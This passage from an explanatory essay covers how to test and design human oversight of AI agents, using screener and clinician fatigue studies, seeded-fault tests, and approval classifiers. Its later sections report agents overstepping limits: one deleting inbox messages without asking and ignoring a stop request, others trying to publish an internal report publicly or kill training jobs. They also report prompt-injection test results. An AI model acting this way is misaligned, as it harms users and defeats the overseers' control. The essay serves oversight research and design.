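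Long shifts and heavy workloads can matter more in combination than separately. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month airport study in which 22 screeners could work for up to an hour instead of the usual 20 minutes. Their catch rate stayed stable when the workload was low or average, but fell over time when it was high. Screeners could stop early if they felt tired, so the study may understate the effect of a compulsory hour. In an earlier study that the paper cites, screeners' catch rate similarly fell from 94 to 87 per cent after half an hour when they had more than 5.4 images a minute. A company that tested reviewers only on quiet days would miss such a decline.

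Comparing conditions takes many more items than measuring an average. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90 to 80 per cent, the company needs about 200 planted items in each condition. The same 400 items can serve two comparisons if the company assigns them at random to quiet or busy days and to early or late in the shift, since each comparison then has about 200 items on each side. Planting 400 items at five a day takes about four months, so a company that needs results sooner has to choose which differences matter most to it.

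New types of fault deserve priority, because reviewers may learn to catch the types already planted but miss those they have never seen. The airport's covert tests served a similar purpose. They also avoided a problem with TIP, which is that a screener who learns that a suspicious bag contains no fictional threat may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

### What logs can and cannot show

Logs are cheaper than planted items, so a company may be tempted to rely on them. Very short decision times can prove that nobody read the items, as in the Cigna case, but smaller changes in decision time are harder to interpret.

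Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied 360 specialists who examined mammograms from over a million women in England. At the start of a session, specialists spent an average of 73.7 seconds on each woman's images and recalled 4.7 per cent of women for further tests. By the 200th woman without a break, they spent 55.1 seconds and recalled 3.2 per cent. They found cancers at about the same rate throughout, and the fall in recalls consisted of false alarms, so the times and recall rates alone could have misled a manager into suspecting that tired specialists were skimming. The researchers could check for missed cancers because they also had records of cancers found through symptoms within three years.

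The researchers suggest that the specialists became less willing to recall women but no worse at telling who had cancer. The specialists were experienced and chose when to take breaks, so the result may not apply to a reviewer with a fixed quota. In a similar Norwegian programme, false alarms fell by 19 per cent over the first 100 cases, but cancers found also fell by about 5 per cent. Logs of speed and recalls would have looked much the same in both countries.

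The override or refusal rate depends on the items as well as the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 per cent of bad changes and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of harmless ones. If a better agent reduces the share of bad changes from 5 to 1 per cent, the refusal rate falls from 5.9 to 2.8 per cent, even though the reviewer is just as careful. Reviewers may also refuse items for reasons other than danger. In the four-month airport study, Buser and colleagues could not treat rejected bags as false alarms, because many may have contained a forbidden bottle of water.

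Rates by hour of shift are also hard to interpret because the work changes during the day. Business travellers with light bags often fly early, and families with fuller ones fly later. In *Night work, circadian rhythm, and cognitive performance*, Riz à Porta, Michel and colleagues analysed about four million decisions by 1,437 screeners. To separate tiredness from the mix of bags, they compared people working at the same hour who had started their shifts at different times. False alarms were slightly more common on night and early morning shifts than on standard morning ones, but the share of planted threats caught did not differ significantly. A software company could make the same comparison if its reviewers start at different times.

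Even after such an adjustment, a fall in refusals late in a shift has more than one possible explanation. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, explains that people may detect fewer targets because they have become less sensitive to them, because they require more evidence before reporting one, or both. The company can distinguish these explanations only by using items whose status it already knows. Logs are more useful as a warning that another seeded test is needed, which the company should run if the median review time per change halves.

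### Testing compliance with oversight rules

A regulator could ask for results like these instead of a description of the oversight procedure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing compliance with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm, for example, that a stop button exists and that overseers have been told about automation bias. In the second, an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect its errors, intervene when necessary and override the right outputs.

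A checklist takes little effort to complete, but a company can pass it with ineffective oversight. For example, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a check that an operator can take control at any time. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

Empirical tests need people trained in experimental methods, and results from a hospital may not apply to a bank. It is unclear how often a company should repeat the tests, or whether a new model or new staff should trigger another round. For some errors, such as unfair decisions, experts may not agree on which outputs are wrong. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the approaches by running an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer.

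That would leave out companies whose paperwork is clear but whose reviewers miss most errors. It might be better to have a checklist that requires a recent test with planted errors, reporting the catch rate, the false-alarm rate and the number of errors planted. Companies could record these results in the template that Gaube and colleagues offer for documenting an oversight arrangement and assessing whether it is effective and feasible. Small companies might share a library of planted errors to reduce the cost, though they would have to replace the errors often enough that reviewers did not learn to recognise them.

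### Rating the human and the AI together

A catch rate measures the reviewer's performance, but the people affected care how often the AI and the reviewer together get the answer right. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. In its main example, an AI agent reads a patient's records, answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and reports its confidence. If its confidence is above a threshold, the answer stands, and otherwise a clinician reviews it.

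Suppose the agent's answer stands in a share *q* of cases and is right in a share *a* of those, and reviewers correctly resolve a share *h* of the rest. Overall reliability is then *qa* + (1 − *q*)*h*. The evaluators choose the cheapest threshold that meets a target on one set of cases, then test it unchanged on a new set. The arrangement passes only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability, not just the average, reaches the target.

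Two agents that perform about equally well alone can need different amounts of review. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. To reach 76 per cent, clinicians would have to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's answers but 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's. Presumably, Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

Evaluators can measure *h* or assume it, as in the clinical example. Chatrath and colleagues therefore propose reporting the lowest value of *h* at which the arrangement would still pass. Suppose the agent's answer stands in 70 per cent of cases and is right in 92 per cent of those. To reach 90 per cent overall, ignoring the margin of error, reviewers must resolve at least 85 per cent of the remaining cases correctly. If they manage only 60 per cent, the whole arrangement is right about 82 per cent of the time.

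A company can test this minimum, like the value of *E* in RobotCorp's safety case. The test should use cases that the agent would send for review. These are likely to be harder than average, so reviewers who resolve 85 per cent of ordinary cases may well do worse on them.

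## Should the procedure be enforced, rewritten or replaced?

Suppose the software company finds that a proper review takes 15 minutes, not the six minutes it planned for. Reviewing all 240 of the agent's daily changes would take 60 hours, but the 12 engineers together have only 24 hours a day for review. The company can make the engineers follow the procedure anyway, rewrite it, redesign the job so that they catch more problems, or give more of the checking to software. It can combine these options, but each has a weakness.

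### Enforcing the procedure

Hospitals have tried hard to get nurses to do the double-checks that policy requires. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, the 2026 systematic review, covers 14 studies, but only four of them evaluated a way to improve adherence:

| Setting | What the hospital did | Adherence before | Adherence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two US rehabilitation units (insulin) | Stickers for the second nurse to sign, training and posters | 35% | 72% |
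| Imaging service of a US children's hospital (infusion pumps) | Reminders, weekly feedback and changes to the workflow | 0% | 90% |
| Large Chinese hospital (high-risk drugs) | A written protocol, barcode scanning and audits | Not reported | 100% |
| Malaysian neonatal unit (dose calculations) | Feedback, lectures, posters and a written procedure | 79.3% | 4.7% |

The first and third results come largely from paperwork. Nurses in the rehabilitation units may have done more checks, or they may have started to record checks they were already doing. The Chinese hospital based its figure on inspections and nursing records. Such records do not necessarily show whether the checks were independent, and in Sydney hardly any checks were independent.

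In Malaysia, observers watched nurses covertly. The researchers blamed the fall mainly on how hard it was to find a second nurse and on nurses' reluctance to interrupt busy colleagues. The training had some effect, since several other steps in giving medicines improved, but it could not make a second nurse available.

None of the four studies showed that fewer errors reached patients. Staff at the US children's hospital caught and corrected four pump-programming errors before the drug was given, but the review does not report how many cases they checked. The review does not establish whether better adherence reduces errors or harm.

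Besides enforcing a rule, that hospital made 24 rounds of small changes. It built the check into the pause the team already took before a procedure, changed the electronic record to match, and dropped its own stickers when staff resisted them. Over 90 per cent of cases started without delay.

The main objection to enforcement is that it doesn't give reviewers more time. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends reserving double-checks for higher-risk situations and budgeting and scheduling the hours they require. To enforce its original rule, the software company would need another 36 hours of engineers' time a day, or 18 more engineers at two hours each. Without that time, enforcement would probably produce more signatures but few extra reviews.

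Software can easily enforce some steps, such as hiding the first engineer's verdict until the second has entered one. The review similarly suggests that nurses enter their calculations separately and let the system flag any difference. Hiding the verdict prevents priming, but it does not make the second engineer read or understand the code. Judging first did not help the physicians in the heart-sound trial.

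### Rewriting the procedure around the work

The engineers have time for 96 proper reviews a day, so the company could choose which 96 changes they see. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats human attention as a limited budget, part of which is spent on every request for approval. Turan's model produces an inverted U, in which asking more often helps up to a point and then does harm. Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 daily actions are dangerous, and a filter sends the most suspicious ones to a reviewer, who gets less careful as the number grows:

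| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Catch rate | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 90% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |
| 100 | 8 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 14% | 1.4 |

The best number depends on how quickly the reviewer tires and how good the filter is. Turan offers the modelling as a reason to study real reviewers, and it cannot replace such studies.

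*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes one way to choose the approval points. Software sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do, then blocks some, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. If it classes a dangerous action as low-risk, nobody sees it. Finer categories may reduce these mistakes but take more work to maintain.

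Yan's experiment partly tested this idea. For one group, a model allowed 8 of the simulated assistant's 18 actions and asked the participant about the other 10, including all 7 that went beyond the user's request. Participants in this group stopped 53.9 per cent of those 7, compared with 59.6 per cent in the group that was asked about every action. They were no stricter, even though 70 per cent of their prompts deserved refusal, compared with 39 per cent in the other group. The session was too short for much fatigue, so choosing more carefully which actions to ask about might still help over a working day.

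A company can also set limits that make some questions unnecessary. A sandbox keeps an agent away from files and networks it does not need, which prevents some kinds of harm whatever the user approves. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. An instruction to the agent is a much weaker limit. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking, and did not stop when she told it to.

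People may be reluctant to set firm limits. In the same experiment, the group that wrote rules beforehand stopped a smaller share of the excessive actions than the group that approved each action, by about 20 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32). Some of the rule-writers joined later without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain. "Never" rules blocked all 31 of the excessive actions they covered, but only 16 of the 140 rules that participants wrote were of this kind. Ten of the 16 concerned private information, the only category in which the task did not require the assistant to do anything. A ban on spending would have blocked the airport ride that the user had asked for. A narrower rule, such as "spend money only on the ride", would avoid this, but somebody would have to write one for each task.

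Another option is to have users approve the plan instead of each command, since Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans. The agent may depart from an approved plan, so software would have to compare its actions with the plan and prompt the user about any differences. Salerno and colleagues similarly want tools to distinguish what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended. They also recommend prompts that show more clearly what an action would do and whether it can be undone, and a way to refuse one action without ruling out the whole approach.

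Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, which is a problem for any attempt to base the rules on what people already do. If engineers approve changes to test files without reading them, the company could make the rules match practice by exempting test files from review, but that wouldn't make the practice safe. The company should first plant faults in test files and find out what happens to them.

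### Redesigning the job

The way a task is presented can also lead reviewers to spend their time badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops with 12 people with grading experience in computer science or psychology. They had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marks for two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started regrading every answer, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One participant said the layout had led them back to old grading habits, even though they knew their task was to oversee the AI.

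The participants then designed interfaces on paper. Two of the four groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests and kept only a button to finish the task. All four grouped or sorted the answers so that overseers could focus on the important ones. Participants suggested looking at tests with zero or full marks, students about to fail, or answers where the AI was least confident.

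These choices affect which errors an overseer can find. Someone who looks only at students about to fail may find marks that are too low, but will miss most that are too high. The workshops did not test whether the new designs helped anyone find more errors.

Faas and colleagues built some of these ideas into the interface that eight tutors used to oversee an AI learning assistant. From week 9, tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors and send messages to students. They also received comments on their feedback, and the researchers revised the assistant's instructions to reflect tutors' requests, such as for hints that gave away less of the answer.

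The tutors most valued the filter, which made the work more varied, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. They had already been sharing anonymised conversations through private channels, so the new page made an existing workaround part of the job. Seven of the eight felt more competent at the task after the changes, and the eighth felt no different.

The interface could not settle what the assistant was supposed to do. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and judged it the opposite way in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can display a shared standard and help people discuss it, but that someone responsible for the assistant has to choose the standard. A seeded test would have the same problem, because nobody can count missed errors without first deciding what an error is.

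The best objection to redesigning the job is that it may make the work more satisfying without making it safer. The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the researchers did not measure how many bad answers the tutors caught. The filter might even make oversight worse if tutors choose interesting conversations and the assistant's worst mistakes are in dull ones. Requiring tutors to review a few random conversations as well would reduce this risk.

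Passi and Singh would divide responsibility for oversight between the companies that build agents and those that deploy them. They recommend that builders:

- let users select part of an output and see the steps that produced it;
- provide controls for limiting and guiding the agent, and explain what each one does;
- select the information users need for the task, such as detailed records for an expert and alerts for a novice.

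Deployers, for their part, should:

- insist on access to records and independent review after an incident, and decide in advance what counts as one;
- give overseers time, training and the authority to halt the agent, revoke its access or have work redone;
- organise oversight at the level of teams and the whole organisation, as well as the individual user.

The advice to deployers addresses causes of failure that a better display cannot fix. If the company's engineers need 60 hours and have 24, a clearer display may save some of the missing hours, but only managers can provide the rest. The advice to builders is harder to apply, because a builder who shows only what users need must guess what that is and may hide the step that went wrong. Passi and Singh also warn that an agent's explanation of its own reasoning can be false, so the steps shown to users should come from a record of its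 actions. They base their recommendations on fieldwork and earlier research, and have not tested whether following them raises the catch rate.

### Relying less on the person

Anthropic made a classifier the default reviewer in Claude Code, mainly on the evidence that it blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands, while paid testers blocked only 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also describes actions that the classifier stopped inside the company. In one case, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, an agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, an agent tried to shut down processes and delete jobs, which would have interrupted model training on hundreds of chips. These examples show that the classifier can prevent serious harm, but they don't show how often it does.

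Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in the mode that skips permission checks. Since the models already resisted nearly all of these attacks, the test gives little evidence of how much the classifier adds.

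The objection is that people still have to set the boundaries, handle whatever the classifier sends back, and judge whether the classifier works, and they may do these jobs no better than they answered prompts.

Setting boundaries requires local knowledge. Sending code to a private repository may be routine, while sending it to a public one is a leak, so the classifier needs information about which destinations a company trusts. Administrators can also specify actions it must never allow. They write these rules in advance for other people's work, and the rules can become as outdated as the hospital policy on lasers.

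Escalations return the hardest cases to the user. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. By then the user may not have answered a prompt for hours, and must take over just when the agent keeps trying actions that the classifier flags as dangerous. This resembles the irony Bainbridge described, in which operators get little practice but must step in when automation fails. But the repeated blocks might also make the user more careful. Anthropic's experiment did not test people in this situation.

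Judging the classifier takes continuing work too. After Apollo Research found weaknesses, Anthropic strengthened the classifier. On a separate test set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Somebody has to repeat the tests after each update and decide whether the trade-off is worth it. At Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions include a block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a block rate is as ambiguous as an approval rate, and someone has to examine a sample of the blocks to estimate how many were necessary.

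The gap may therefore move from users who don't read prompts to administrators who don't revisit their rules. That could still be an improvement, because a company can test one set of rules and correct it for everybody, which it can't do with the attention of thousands of users. But a mistake in the shared rules affects everybody at once.

### Matching the response to the decision

Because people cannot approve every action an AI agent takes, international guidance from 2026 on managing the risks of agents recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Developers and deployers can combine prior approval with live monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems, and can relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

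It makes sense to adjust human intervention to a system's record, but a good record is weaker evidence than it seems. Even after 300 harmless actions in a row, about 1 per cent of the system's actions could still be dangerous, and the record does not show whether reviewers would catch them.

How easily a mistake can be undone determines when the check has to happen. If a company can easily undo a mistake, it can review a sample afterwards, but it has to stop a leak of customers' data beforehand. The number of checks determines whether people can do them at all. A person is most useful when they have information the software lacks, such as whether the user wants a document to be public. The software may be better at working out what a long command will do. In that case, the company should have the person decide whether the document may be public, not whether to approve the command.

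| Harm | Number of decisions | Does the overseer have information the software lacks? | Response to try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | Few | Yes | Enforce an independent check and pay for the time |
| Irreversible | Many | Yes | Rewrite the procedure to set firm limits and ask only what the person knows |
| Irreversible | Many | No | Use automated checks and firm limits, and withhold dangerous permissions if tests go badly |
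| Reversible | Many | Yes | Redesign the job around samples, with feedback and a way to undo mistakes |
| Reversible | Many | No | Use automated checks and test them regularly |

The software company might need several of these. Suppose 40 of the 240 daily changes affect payments or customers' data. Reviewing each of those twice, independently, would take 20 hours. The remaining four hours would allow reviews of 16 other changes, chosen at random. Only software would check the other 184 changes each day, so the company should not let the agent do anything irreversible in them.

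### Lowering the safety claim

The four responses may all fail to raise the catch rate enough. In that case, the safety claim has to be weakened to what the tests support. In the RobotCorp example, the company had to catch over 97.5 per cent of harmful changes to stay within its limit on the probability of harm. If the best arrangement catches only 60 per cent, the probability of harm is 1 in 2,500, which is 16 times the limit. Allowing for the test's margin of error would make it higher.

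Whoever is responsible for the decision can accept that risk openly, limit the harm the agent could do by removing some of its permissions, or decide not to deploy it. Keeping the old figure because the procedure still requires a human review would repeat the mistake Haddon-Cave called "paper safety". The software company can likewise no longer claim that an engineer reviews every change.
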